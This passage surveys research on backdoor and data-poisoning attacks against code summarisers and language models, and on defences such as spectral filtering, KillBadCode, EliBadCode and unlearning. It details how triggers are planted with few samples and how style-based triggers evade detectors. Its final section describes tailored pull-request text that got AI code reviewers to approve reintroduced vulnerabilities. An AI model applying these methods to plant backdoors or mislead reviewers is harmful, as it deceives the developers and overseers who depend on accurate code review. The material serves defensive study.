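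According to the study's abstract, poisoning 20 of the 454,451 samples in the full Java training set "successfully implants backdoors". The high success rates come from a smaller set of 300,000 samples, and the table shows both.

| Model and trigger | 20 poisoned in 300,000 | 20 poisoned in 454,451 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeT5, fixed | 82.9% | 2.16% |
| CodeT5, grammar | 51.8% | 14.1% |
| CodeT5, model-written | under 2% | 0% |
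| CodeT5+, fixed | 61.1% | 2.94% |
| CodeT5+, grammar | 10.3% | 0.16% |
| CodeT5+, model-written | 49.4% | 0.02% |

PLBART is missing from the table because none of the attacks on it worked with 100,000 training functions or more.

In the full dataset, the best attack succeeded 14.1% of the time, failing about six times in seven. That rate still shows that the model learned the trigger, since ordinary functions almost never produced the target sentence. A rate of 0.02%, or about two functions in 10,000, is too low to show this. Each failure could also expose the attack, because a poisoned model that misses the trigger may describe the malicious code correctly to the reviewer.

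The decline between the two columns is surprisingly sharp, since the model sees the same twenty poisoned functions ten times in either case and the number of clean ones grows by only half. Some of the difference may be chance. More clean data should not help an attacker, yet grammar triggers on CodeT5 succeeded about 10% of the time with 250,000 training functions and 51.8% with 300,000. The experiments therefore don't establish a dataset size beyond which twenty samples stop working, or show whether forty would have been enough for the full dataset.

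They do show that the poisoning rate alone is a poor measure of danger. At a rate of 0.01%, CodeT5 and CodeT5+ did not respond to the trigger when trained on 10,000 functions but did when trained on 200,000, because the smaller set contained one poisoned function and the larger set twenty. The number of poisoned functions is not a sufficient measure either. On PLBART, eight in 10,000 gave fixed triggers a success rate of 89.1%, while twenty in 100,000 had no effect.

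All the larger experiments updated the model after every function. Small batches are common when a developer has little memory, but a developer with 300,000 functions and better hardware would probably use larger ones. Nobody has measured how much protection larger batches would give at that scale.

### The spectral filter against sparse poison

Wang and colleagues ran the spectral filter on two poisoned datasets. One had eight poisoned functions in 10,000 and the other had twenty in 300,000. The filter found none of them, even with the fixed trigger. (The abstract implies that this test used the full set of 454,451, but it did not.)

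The test was hard for the filter because the researchers, following earlier practice, removed only one and a half times as many examples as they had poisoned. They removed 12 functions from the first dataset and 30 from the second, so a poisoned function had to rank near the very top to be caught. A defender who discarded 5% of the data might have caught some, but would also have lost thousands of clean examples.

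The poisoned samples were also too small a share of the data to have much influence on the direction along which the filter measures. Tran and colleagues proved that the filter works if the poisoned and clean groups are far enough apart. The distance their proof requires is about 87 standard deviations in the first dataset and 300 in the second, compared with 11 at a 5% poisoning rate, although the filter can work with less.

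Le and colleagues found better settings for the filter, but they tested them only at poisoning rates of 1% and above, so the settings may not help here. Counting repeated descriptions would probably have exposed the poison in the AFRAIDOOR experiment, but it is less useful when the target sentence appears only twenty times among 300,000 descriptions. The sentence could easily rank below programmers' stock phrases.

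The filter is also slow on large datasets. Wang and colleagues report that its running time grows with the square of the number of examples because of a matrix multiplication, which they call impractical. Comparing every example with every other takes 100 million comparisons for 10,000 functions and 90 billion for 300,000, which is 900 times the work for 30 times the data. This may be a limitation of the implementation, though, since standard methods can find the direction of greatest variation without comparing all pairs, in time that grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples.

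### Large general models

CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART are small, older models, and many reviewers now read summaries from general-purpose models trained on far more text. If the success of poisoning depended on the percentage of training data that was poisoned, that extra text would dilute an attacker's contribution almost to nothing.

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this idea in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Larger models received proportionally more clean text, as is usual.

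The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but at none with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest's, yet the attack was about equally effective on both. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, much longer than a typical poisoned function, so 250 of them can't be compared directly with twenty functions.

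The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, the trigger and then hundreds of random tokens, and a poisoned model produced similar nonsense when the trigger appeared in its input. Anthropic says the researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it without further training. A reviewer would see at once that a page of random characters was wrong, whereas a false summary has to be fluent and plausible enough for the reviewer to move on.

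A second experiment came somewhat closer to a backdoored explainer. Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open-weight model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after the trigger. The model can't do this by repeating a memorised string, because the German must follow from the preceding text. Again, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. But a switch to German is easy to notice, and the model did not have to write anything untrue.

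This experiment also shows that large batches don't guarantee safety, since each Pythia update used 1,024 pieces of text. When the researchers put more poisoned examples in each batch, the model needed more of them in total. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates containing poison, so fewer poisoned examples would be needed if they were spread across more batches. Their hypothesis resembles Wang and colleagues' explanation, but the dilution that weakened the backdoor in CodeT5 is a separate effect.

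The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, which is closer to how developers make a summariser. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The formula they fitted to the results gives the success rate for $\beta$ poisoned examples in a training set of $n$:

$$\text{success} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

According to this formula, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples for 80% success in a set of 1,000, and only about 34 in a set of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so only the general pattern is reliable. When they taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German, success passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the set contained 1,000 or 100,000 examples.

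These results contrast with the sharp decline of CodeT5 and CodeT5+ on the full Java dataset. Larger models may be better at learning from a few examples, or the number of poisoned functions may have been too close to the minimum. On GPT-3.5-turbo, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. Developers often raise the learning rate when they use larger batches, which could bring back some of the risk that the larger batches remove.

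*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a similar threshold for a simpler behaviour. Researchers fine-tuned Llama models and GPT-3.5-turbo on sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples so that a trigger would produce the single word "Sure". The rate of "Sure" responses to the trigger approached 100% with 20 to 50 poisoned examples. A model can learn a longer fixed string, such as the false sentence about loading training data, in much the same way, by memorising it.

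Later training can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained their poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo models further on examples of German questions answered in English, and 100 examples were enough to bring the backdoor's success rate below 30%. Similar training almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia. However, these examples opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who does not suspect false summaries would have no reason to write equivalent examples to counter them.

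### Harder behaviours in 2026

Anthropic left open whether a near-constant number of poisoned documents would also be enough for more complex behaviours, such as backdooring code. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes the same limitation and adds that the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading models.

The clearest evidence so far suggests that harder behaviours need far more poisoned documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, then turned them into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The planted behaviour was to run an attacker's command on the user's machine. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack never worked at any model size. With 2,500, the highest success rate was 1.4%, in a single training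 run.

When they poisoned 0.1% of the text (about half a million documents, judging by their smaller runs), the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test requests. That measure suits an attacker who can keep trying, but a reviewer usually reads one summary, so the per-attempt success rate of 50.9% is the fairer comparison. With a different kind of trigger, the 32-attempt figure was only 10.5%.

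The comparison with gibberish is somewhat uneven because Hu and colleagues put their models through several stages of clean training after the poisoning, while the 72 models that learned gibberish had none. Some of the extra poison may have been necessary for the backdoor to survive those stages. A developer who builds a summariser on a poisoned general model would also train it further, so 250 documents is probably too low an estimate for an attack that has to survive that training.

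The command was also a fixed string. Hu and colleagues say it is still an open question whether an attacker can plant behaviour that adapts to each case as durably. A false summary fitted to a particular function would be one example. None of these studies of general models planted a false description of code, fixed or adapted.

It is also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. In the agent study, the attack's success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% for the smallest model to 92.7% for the largest. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) instead used poisoned public discussions to make models favour a particular name without a trigger. After training to follow instructions, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. The two studies differed in both the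 behaviour they implanted and the later training, and either difference could explain the opposite trends.

*Kerkoporta* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on the number of poisoned examples alone. It fine-tuned coding agents with 4 and 9 billion parameters. Attacks already worked well at the lower poisoning rate on tasks like those in the training data, but on unfamiliar tasks success depended much more on the rate. Wang and colleagues drew their training and test functions from the same dataset, so their 82.9% applies only to familiar code. Malicious code written for another project could look quite different, and a backdoor built from twenty examples might be much less reliable there.

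## 2024 to 2026: newer detectors and the triggers they miss

The spectral filter misses sparse poison, and ONION flags too much clean code because it checks each function by itself. Researchers published several alternatives in 2024 and 2025. Some remove suspicious examples before training, one changes how the model learns, and others repair the finished model or clean its input code. Only defences that work after training can help someone who downloads a finished summariser.

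### KillBadCode and unnatural tokens

*Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces KillBadCode, a filter based on ONION's idea that deleting the trigger makes code more predictable. Deleting an ordinary token from a single function can have the same effect, so KillBadCode adds up each token's effect over the whole dataset.

It first trains a very simple language model, which predicts each token from the three before it, on a small amount of trusted code. It then goes through the suspect data, deletes one token at a time and records any improvement. The score of a token $w$ is

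$$S(w)=\sum_{s}\;\sum_{i:\,s_i=w}\max\big(0,\;H(s)-H(s_{-i})\big)$$

where $H(s)$ is the model's average surprise at the tokens of function $s$, and $s_{-i}$ is the same function without its $i$-th token. KillBadCode treats the highest-scoring tokens as triggers and removes every example that contains one.

Suppose deleting an unusual but innocent name improves a function by 0.03, and the name appears in 50 functions. Deleting a trigger token improves a function by only 0.02, but the token appears in 1,000. The innocent name looks more suspicious within a single function, but summed over the whole dataset, it scores 1.5 and the trigger scores 20.

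Sun and colleagues tested KillBadCode against five kinds of trigger, two made of dead code and three of altered names. The tasks were defect detection, clone detection (deciding whether two functions do the same thing), code search and code repair, with 1% of the data poisoned each time. KillBadCode flagged every poisoned sample and, on average, 8.3% of the clean ones. At those rates, filtering a training set of 100,000 functions, 1,000 of them poisoned, would remove all the poisoned functions and about 8,200 clean ones. In defect detection, the attack success rate fell from 99.24% to 33.53%, close to the 30.82% that a clean model reached through ordinary mistakes.

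None of the tasks was summarisation. KillBadCode should still catch the same triggers in a summariser's training set, because it examines only the code and the code search data came from CodeSearchNet.

It is also fast, with the shortest run taking five minutes. On one dataset the simple model needed 20 minutes, while CodeBERT needed over six hours and the much larger CodeLlama over 21. The larger models also did worse. CodeBERT wrongly flagged 65% of the clean samples and CodeLlama 93%. Sun and colleagues explain that a large model can use the rest of the function as context, so it rates an odd token as less unlikely.

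Sun and colleagues' test excluded Li and colleagues' model-written triggers, which suit the surrounding code and should be the hardest case for this method. They left these triggers out because a person has to review the candidates. Their data suggest the omission matters. In a comparison of 20 functions of each kind, an attacker's dead code made the functions less natural, but dead code written by programmers did not, apparently because it fitted its context.

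Adding up scores also works only if tokens repeat. AFRAIDOOR, which was not among the five kinds of trigger, uses variable names that differ from function to function. If an attacker plants twenty samples among 300,000, each trigger token has only twenty chances to add to its score.

The paper also casts doubt on CodeDetector, which had found every dead-code sample in Li and colleagues' tests. CodeDetector looks for single tokens that sharply reduce performance. When Sun and colleagues tried it on a grammar trigger, no single token lowered the score by more than 0.01, because the model had learned to respond to the whole line. They had rebuilt CodeDetector from its description and got no reply when they asked its designers for help, so the failure may be due to a flaw in their copy.

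### Better settings for the spectral filter

Le and colleagues studied how much better settings could improve the old spectral filter. This filter is the only one of these defences whose main test used planted backdoors in a summariser. They had to retrain the summariser for each of their 252 experiments, so the work took 1,260 hours on powerful graphics processors, or about five hours per experiment.

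Using more directions of variation in the filter helped most clearly at a 1% poisoning rate. The attack success rate after filtering averaged 10.8% with ten or more directions, compared with 97.8% with three or fewer. This is probably because a few poisoned samples add little variation, so their trace does not show up in the first few directions. Le and colleagues recommend using fewer directions for heavier poisoning, but the evidence for that is weak. At a 5% poisoning rate, attack success averaged 75.9% with few directions and 82.2% with many, a difference smaller than the margins of error.

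A defender has to guess the poisoning rate to choose a setting. Le and colleagues suggest treating a test score far above published results as a sign of heavy poisoning, but this works only if the test data is also poisoned.

They also looked for a way to compare settings without retraining. The usual measure, the share of poisoned samples that the filter removes, was a poor guide to whether the backdoor survived (a correlation of 0.31). The share of clean samples among those the filter keeps was a much better guide (0.76). Calculating either measure requires knowing which samples are poisoned, so researchers who planted the poison can do it but a real defender cannot.

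A smaller test used Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer model with 1.5 billion parameters, at a 1% poisoning rate. When the number of directions was raised from 10 to 50, the attack's success rate after filtering fell from 25% to 12.5% for renamed variables and from 100% to 50% for grammar triggers, but stayed at 100% for fixed dead code. These percentages may be based on only a handful of functions.

### DeCE and the loss function

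DeCE, a 2024 defence, changes not the data but the loss function, the formula that turns the model's errors into corrections. If the model gives the right word probability $p$, the standard loss is $-\log p$. Its slope has size $1/p$, which is 2 when $p$ is 0.5 and 1,000 when $p$ is 0.001. A target sentence unrelated to the code starts out very improbable, so a few poisoned samples can strongly influence training.

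In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain that DeCE limits this influence in two ways. It calculates the loss from deliberately altered, or "deceptive", probabilities, and it softens the target so that the training answer no longer counts as 100% certain. For instance, if the altered probability could never fall below 0.05, the slope could never exceed 20.

An advantage of this approach is that it does not depend on what the trigger looks like. However, the developer has to control the training, and limiting large corrections also affects rare but legitimate examples. In tests by Chen and colleagues, summarisers trained with DeCE scored within 0.3 BLEU points of ordinary ones, so DeCE did little harm to general quality. Those tests did not involve planted backdoors, so they do not show how well DeCE would stop a poisoned summariser from writing its target sentence.

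### EliBadCode and the search for the trigger

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe EliBadCode in *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding*. The method takes a finished model that may contain a backdoor, reconstructs the trigger by searching for a name that pushes the model towards one particular answer, and then retrains the model to ignore that name.

For a candidate answer $y$, the search looks for the trigger $t$ that minimises

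$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}\big(M(x_i\oplus t),\,y\big)$$

where $x_i\oplus t$ is a clean function with $t$ inserted in one of its names, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the model $M$ is from answering $y$. If one answer is much easier to force than the others, the model probably has a backdoor for it.

CodeBERT's vocabulary has 50,265 tokens, so there are about $3\times10^{23}$ possible five-token triggers. EliBadCode narrows the search by discarding tokens that could not legally appear in a name, which for Java leaves 15,838 tokens and cuts the number of combinations by a factor of about 320. It then guides the search with the model's gradients, which show how the loss would respond to small changes.

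A search like this can also turn up odd names that confuse any model. In Sun and colleagues' example, the real trigger worked on every name in the function, but a confusing name worked only in certain places. EliBadCode therefore tests candidate triggers where the model is normally least sensitive. In one test, this cut the search from 52 rounds to 25. Once it finds a trigger, it removes any tokens that make little difference.

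In the second part, called unlearning, the defender inserts the reconstructed trigger into a fifth of a set of clean examples, keeps the correct answers and trains the model on the whole set. EliBadCode changes only the model's last layer, because retraining all of it on so little data could damage its other abilities. The table gives the attack success rates before and after unlearning, as ranges over CodeBERT, CodeT5 and a similar model, UniXcoder.

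| Trigger | Defect detection, before | Defect detection, after | Clone detection, before | Clone detection, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed function name | 98.5–100% | 0.2–2.4% | 100% | 3.2–5.9% |
| A short addition to a name | 99.5–99.9% | 2.0–3.3% | 100% | 5.0–8.1% |
| AFRAIDOOR | 95.3–96.4% | 9.7–10.6% | 93.1–95.3% | 14.1–16.2% |

After extra training on the same amount of clean code but without a reconstructed trigger, the first two attacks still succeeded more than 92% of the time. EliBadCode raised no false alarms on six clean models. It was weakest against AFRAIDOOR, perhaps because that attack has no single name to reconstruct.

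Finding the trigger took 23 to 53 minutes, far less time than training a model takes. The search needs about 30 clean examples for each possible answer, and it failed with fewer than 20. The unlearning used clean examples equal to 10% of the training data, which someone who only downloaded the model may not have. The defender also needs full access to the model's parameters, so EliBadCode cannot directly check a commercial model that runs on someone else's servers.

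Sun and colleagues did not test EliBadCode on summarisation, and the method does not transfer easily. It can try both of a defect detector's possible answers, but a summariser can write any sentence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $5\times10^{51}$ possible eleven-token sequences. For code search, EliBadCode looks for the trigger and the attacker's chosen query word together. A similar search might work for summarisation, but a whole sentence is much harder to guess than a word.

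### CodePurify and suspicious statements

CodePurify, a defence from 2024, leaves the model as it is and cleans each piece of code before the model reads it. It hides one statement at a time and measures the entropy of the model's answer, a number that is low when the model is nearly certain:

$$H=-\sum_{y}P(y)\log_2 P(y)$$

Suppose a poisoned defect detector is 99% sure a function is safe, which gives an entropy of 0.08 bits. If its confidence falls to 60% when one line is hidden, the entropy rises to 0.97 bits. The detector's certainty depended on that line, so the line may be the trigger. CodePurify then has a language model replace it with something harmless.

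A user could apply this to a downloaded summariser without any training data, but the model would have to process each new function once for every hidden statement. Summaries also carry a further risk. A harmful function may do its damage in one line, and a clean model's summary should change when that line is removed. If a tool replaced the line, the summary would describe the altered code and wrongly reassure the reviewer.

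### Triggers made of coding style

KillBadCode, EliBadCode and CodePurify all look for something an attacker has added to the code, whether a token, a name or a statement. But an attacker can also rewrite existing code. Programmers can write a loop, add one to a counter or declare a variable in several ways without changing what the program does.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, used less common ways of writing equivalent code as triggers. They listed 25 such forms and measured how often each appears in a very large collection of public code. Rare forms work better as triggers because every clean function with the same form trains the model to answer correctly when it sees that form. In one defect-detection experiment, the attack succeeded less than half the time on average when 60% of the clean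 functions contained the form.

The researchers tested five tasks, including summarisation, for which they used CodeBERT and poisoned 10% of the training data. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Trigger | Java | Go | JavaScript | PHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare style feature | 97.0% | 97.8% | 90.0% | 92.2% |
| Two style features together | 98.6% | 97.2% | 89.6% | 92.0% |
| AFRAIDOOR | 95.6% | 99.4% | 74.2% | 99.8% |
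| A short addition to names | 94.8% | 97.8% | 76.6% | 96.4% |
| Dead code | 99.4% | 100% | 87.6% | 100% |

BLEU scores on clean code stayed within 0.8 points of the clean model's. Style triggers were therefore about as reliable as the older kinds, but only at a very high poisoning rate. A 10% rate would mean poisoning about 16,500 functions in a training set the size of CodeXGLUE's Java portion.

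The best evidence for lower poisoning rates comes from code translation and code repair, which resemble summarisation because the model writes out its answer. At a 1% poisoning rate, style triggers succeeded 78.3% of the time in translation and 97.7% in repair. At 5%, both figures were above 96%. Translation is probably the closer comparison, since its output, like a summary, depends on what the whole function does. Defect detection and clone detection require only a yes or a no, so their results are weaker evidence about summarisation.

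### How well defences find style triggers

Ye and colleagues ran four detectors on the poisoned data: the spectral filter, activation clustering, and two newer methods, BadActs and DAN, which also look for abnormal activity inside the model. The paper contradicts itself about its headline result. According to the abstract, the detection rate for style triggers was on average more than 25.13% lower than for inserted ones, but in the results section, 25.13% is an upper limit on the detection rate itself.

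The figures for two other models are clearer. On CodeT5, the four detectors found an average of 18.4% of the samples with style triggers, compared with 52% to 66% of those with older kinds of trigger. On StarCoder, a larger model with 3 billion parameters, they found 21.1%, compared with 54% to 62%. On StarCoder, activation clustering found the most, at 48.4%, but it also flagged more than a quarter of the clean samples.

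People had trouble spotting style triggers too. Ye and colleagues recruited 20 participants with computer science backgrounds, told half of them about backdoors in image models and the other half about backdoors in language models, and took a majority vote within each group. The groups found 42% and 50% of the samples with style triggers, compared with 92% and 100% of those with dead code. They also found 58% and 75% of AFRAIDOOR's samples. The three engineers in the original AFRAIDOOR study had found only 4.45%, which shows how much such results depend on the set-up. In Ye and colleagues' study, at least a fifth of the samples were poisoned and ten people voted on each.

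A defender can also remove the style by rewriting all code in one standard form, which works if the defender standardises the right feature. In a defect-detection test at a 5% poisoning rate, replacing the attacker's rare loop form with another form of the same loop cut the attack's success from 89.1% to 7.2%. Standardising a different feature had no effect. Converting every loop to the attacker's form raised success to 99.2%, though a defender who always chose the most common form would probably avoid this.

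Asking a language model to rewrite the code is less work, because nobody has to list the features first. Ye and colleagues gave ten models 100 poisoned samples for each kind of trigger. On average, rewriting removed 63.45% of the style triggers and 97.03% of the older kinds. The second figure is the mean for three kinds of trigger, although Ye and colleagues describe it as a minimum, and the average for short additions to names was lower, at 95.1%. Llama 3 removed the most style triggers, 76.67%. A Qwen model removed the fewest, 48.17%, although Ye and colleagues name it as the best defence against them.

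These rates measure how often the trigger was removed, not how often the resulting summary was accurate. Ye and colleagues consider the method too slow and expensive for millions of training examples. Checking a single function costs a reviewer far less because it needs only one rewrite, but at the average rate an attacker's style would still survive about a third of the time.

KillBadCode, DeCE, EliBadCode and CodePurify were not among the four detectors, so they can only be judged by how they work. KillBadCode would probably struggle, because an unusual loop can consist entirely of common tokens, and removing every function that contains them would discard much of the dataset. EliBadCode searches only for names, so it could not reconstruct a loop. CodePurify might notice a style confined to one statement but miss one spread over the function. DeCE seems the most promising to test, because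 it makes no assumption about the trigger's form.

Other attackers have tried to make triggers work more widely rather than hide them better. STAB, which Chang and colleagues presented in February 2026, searches for triggers that still work when the victim's training data differ from the attacker's.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

Some models learn from ordinary data to respond to triggers, without any attack on their training. This weakness is called a natural backdoor. In June 2026, Chen and colleagues reported a search for natural backdoors in code models trained only on clean data. They used the search from EliBadCode, a tool built by an overlapping group.

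For summarisation, the researchers looked for a name that would make the model replace one word with its opposite, such as "open" with "close" or "read" with "write". They tested CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder on twelve targets each, spread over four tasks. They tested two larger models, StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder, on only the four summarisation targets, which brought the total to 44 scenarios. They later added a sixth model, GPT-3.5, by using a smaller copy of it.

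The search found triggers throughout, but those for summarisation were weak. Their success rates ranged from 1% to 22% across 20 scenarios, compared with nearly 100% for many planted backdoors. Defect detection was more vulnerable, with one trigger working 74% of the time on UniXcoder. Even a weak trigger can cause a serious error. In one case, changing a single piece of text in the code made StarCoder describe a function that closes an item as one that opens a project.

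### How biased data create triggers

Chen and colleagues traced these weaknesses to uneven patterns in the training data. For each token $t$ they calculated $x_t$, the share of its appearances that occur with the target word, and compared it with the average over all tokens:

$$z_t=\frac{x_t-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average share and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. They called a token biased if $z_t$ was above 3. Suppose that, on average, 2% of a token's appearances are in functions whose description contains "read", with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. A token with a share of 17% would have a $z_t$ of 10. A model can lower its training error by learning to predict "read" in the summary from that token rather than from what the function does.

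Every natural trigger examined in CodeBERT contained at least one biased token. Removing that token usually weakened the trigger much more than removing any other. But the most biased tokens did little alone, so the combination of tokens also matters. In a test on defect detection, changes to the training procedure, such as the batch size or the number of passes, made hardly any difference.

The four summarisation triggers listed for CodeBERT make the finding less mysterious, because each contains a form of the word that the model was supposed to produce. A function with "write" in its variable names usually does write something, and a hurried human reader might draw the same wrong conclusion. These triggers are more like misleading labels than an attacker's secret mark. The StarCoder example is more worrying because the text that changed the summary had no obvious connection with opening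 anything.

### From one model to another

The same natural backdoor can appear in separately trained models because the models learn from the same biases. Chen and colleagues found that triggers transferred best between different models trained on the same dataset, and less well between two copies of one model, one trained on Python and the other on Java.

An attacker could use this against a model whose parameters are secret. The researchers had GPT-3.5 summarise Java functions from a collection of about 170,000, and trained a model with 350 million parameters to imitate the summaries. They then searched the small model for triggers and tried them on GPT-3.5. The attack worked for one of the four targets, 12% of the time. Triggers for two others failed to transfer, and the search found no working trigger for the fourth even in the small model. GPT-3.5 is now old, and the experiment does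 not show whether current models share the weakness.

### Defences against natural backdoors

Chen and colleagues also tested five defences against natural triggers. Their tests are the only available comparison of several newer methods on summarisation. The table shows how often the triggers still changed the summary.

| Defence | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 16.0% | 3.0% |
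| Activation clustering | 12.6% | 17.2% | 5.4% |
| KillBadCode | 9.0% | 9.4% | 7.8% |
| DeCE | 7.4% | 18.3% | 6.7% |
| CodePurify | 6.2% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| Unlearning | 2.2% | 6.3% | 2.0% |

(The rates without a defence do not match the averages from the paper's first experiment, which were 5.8%, 13.3% and 3.6%, so small differences in the table mean little.)

Only unlearning lowered the rate on all three models. It also reduced natural triggers in every other task, though it lowered summarisation scores by 0.7 to 1.3 BLEU points. The other defences are less suited to natural triggers. Activation clustering and KillBadCode remove unusual training examples, but the bias here comes from large numbers of normal ones. DeCE limits the influence of a few extreme examples, which a bias running through the whole dataset does not depend on. Natural triggers also change the model's internal representations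 less. In CodeBERT's last layer, planted triggers moved a function's representation almost three times as far.

Unlearning avoids these difficulties because it does not have to recognise anything as abnormal. It retrains the model on a known trigger paired with correct answers to remove the false link. The comparison also favours unlearning, because EliBadCode's search supplied the triggers for both the retraining and the test. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that a trigger the search missed could work almost as well as before.

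Their own tool, ScanNBT, is meant to miss fewer triggers. EliBadCode keeps refining one solution and tends to return variations on it. After ten rounds without improvement, ScanNBT records the best trigger and starts again with that trigger's tokens excluded. In summarisation, its triggers succeeded slightly more often on average than EliBadCode's (7.39% compared with 6.84%) and repeated fewer tokens. With either tool, searching for a single pair of words took about four to five hours on CodeBERT, so checking every word that could reverse the meaning of a summary would take far longer. Both tools search only for names, so they could not find a natural trigger in the form of a loop or the layout of the code.

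## 2026: sound models misled by the text around the code

An attacker may be able to get a false summary without a trigger, by writing next to the code that it is safe. Several studies in 2026 measured how well this works on models that nobody had tampered with. If it works well enough, few attackers would bother to poison a summariser.

Most of these studies asked a model to decide whether code contained a vulnerability (a flaw an attacker could exploit), not to describe the code, so their results apply to summaries only by analogy. A summary can describe a dangerous operation correctly without judging it, so a model that gives the wrong verdict might still describe the code accurately.

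### Summaries that follow names and habits

There is less evidence on summaries themselves, but it shows that a sound model can misdescribe code even without a false claim beside it. In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (2026), researchers made small changes to programs and had GPT-4 summarise the results. One program divided the number of stored items by the available space to decide when to make more room. When the researchers changed the division to a multiplication, GPT-4 still described a division, apparently because it recognised a familiar kind of function and described how such functions normally work. Other summaries were so general that they fitted both the original and the changed program.

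*On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) reports that misleading names can also push a summary in a particular direction. Replacing a function's name hurt summaries more than replacing the name of an input or a variable, even though the function's name appeared only about once in the code. A misleading name gives an attacker much less control over the summary's wording than AFRAIDOOR's renamed variables do, but it requires no access to the model or its training data.

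### Files described as free of bugs

The largest effect comes from *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, first released in March 2026). The researchers gave six models 247 files with a known vulnerability and 250 files in which programmers had fixed one. They asked about each file twice, once in neutral terms and once after stating that it had no vulnerability of the relevant type. The table shows how many files each model flagged as vulnerable.

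| Model | Vulnerable files, neutral | Vulnerable files, "no bugs" | Fixed files, neutral | Fixed files, "no bugs" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

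GPT-4o-mini's detection rate fell from 97.2% to 3.6%. Four other models' rates fell by between 16 and 60 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.5's rate fell by 6.9 points, which was not statistically significant.

The collapse looks different when the results for fixed files are included. GPT-4o-mini had flagged nearly every file, fixed or not, so its 97.2% detection rate showed little ability to tell the two apart. When told that the code was sound, it passed nearly every file. In all six models, the gap between the flag rates for vulnerable and fixed files widened after the false statement, and for Sonnet 4.5 it grew from under 2 points to over 20. Some of the alarms on fixed files were justified, because the files contained other bugs. Even correct verdicts often rested on the wrong reasons. When Alexopoulos and colleagues read the justifications the models gave under neutral wording, between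 46% and 71% pointed to something other than the known vulnerability.

The drop therefore measures a change in how readily the model raises an alarm more than a loss of skill, though this doesn't help a reviewer whose tool has just passed a dangerous file.

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, found the same pattern in eight models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They varied three things while keeping the code fixed: how they worded the task (framing), what an earlier check had supposedly concluded (anchoring), and who had supposedly written the code (the halo effect). Each had a reassuring and an alarming version. They measured a model's susceptibility as

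$$\frac{|R_{\text{alarming}} - R_{\text{reassuring}}|}{R_{\text{neutral}}}$$

where $R$ is the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags. If a model flags 80% under neutral wording, 84% under alarming wording and 60% under reassuring wording, its susceptibility is 24/80, or 30%. The averages were 33.2% for framing, 23.5% for anchoring and 18.4% for the halo effect. These figures are not the share of vulnerabilities that reassuring words hid, since part of each gap can come from the alarming version.

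On the functions for which Shahriar and colleagues also had fixed versions, a one-point rise in detections came with a rise of about 0.99 points in false alarms. They compare this to a volume knob. However, GPT 5.2 unexpectedly flagged less code after being told that an earlier analysis had found it vulnerable. The code author's reputation and earlier verdicts affected the detection of flaws that require following a program's state more than the detection of flaws with an obvious visual pattern.

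### False descriptions in pull requests

In the March study, the researchers put the "no bugs" statement in their own question, which an attacker would not normally control. Alexopoulos and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with text that an attacker can write: pull request descriptions, commit messages and code comments. They reintroduced 33 old vulnerabilities into copies of 20 real projects and had the projects' automated reviewers, Claude Code or CodeRabbit, examine the changes.

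With a bare description, the reviewers rejected 29 of the 33 changes. Standard misleading phrases turned only one rejection into an approval in 264 attempts, and the reviewer rejected that change in all five repeat reviews. Some phrases made the reviewer suspicious. But when the researchers adapted the text to the particular reviewer over several attempts, they got 32 of the 33 changes approved, including all 17 sent to Claude Code. The pipelines used Claude 4.5 models, so even a model that is rarely misled by a bare assertion may accept a tailored argument.

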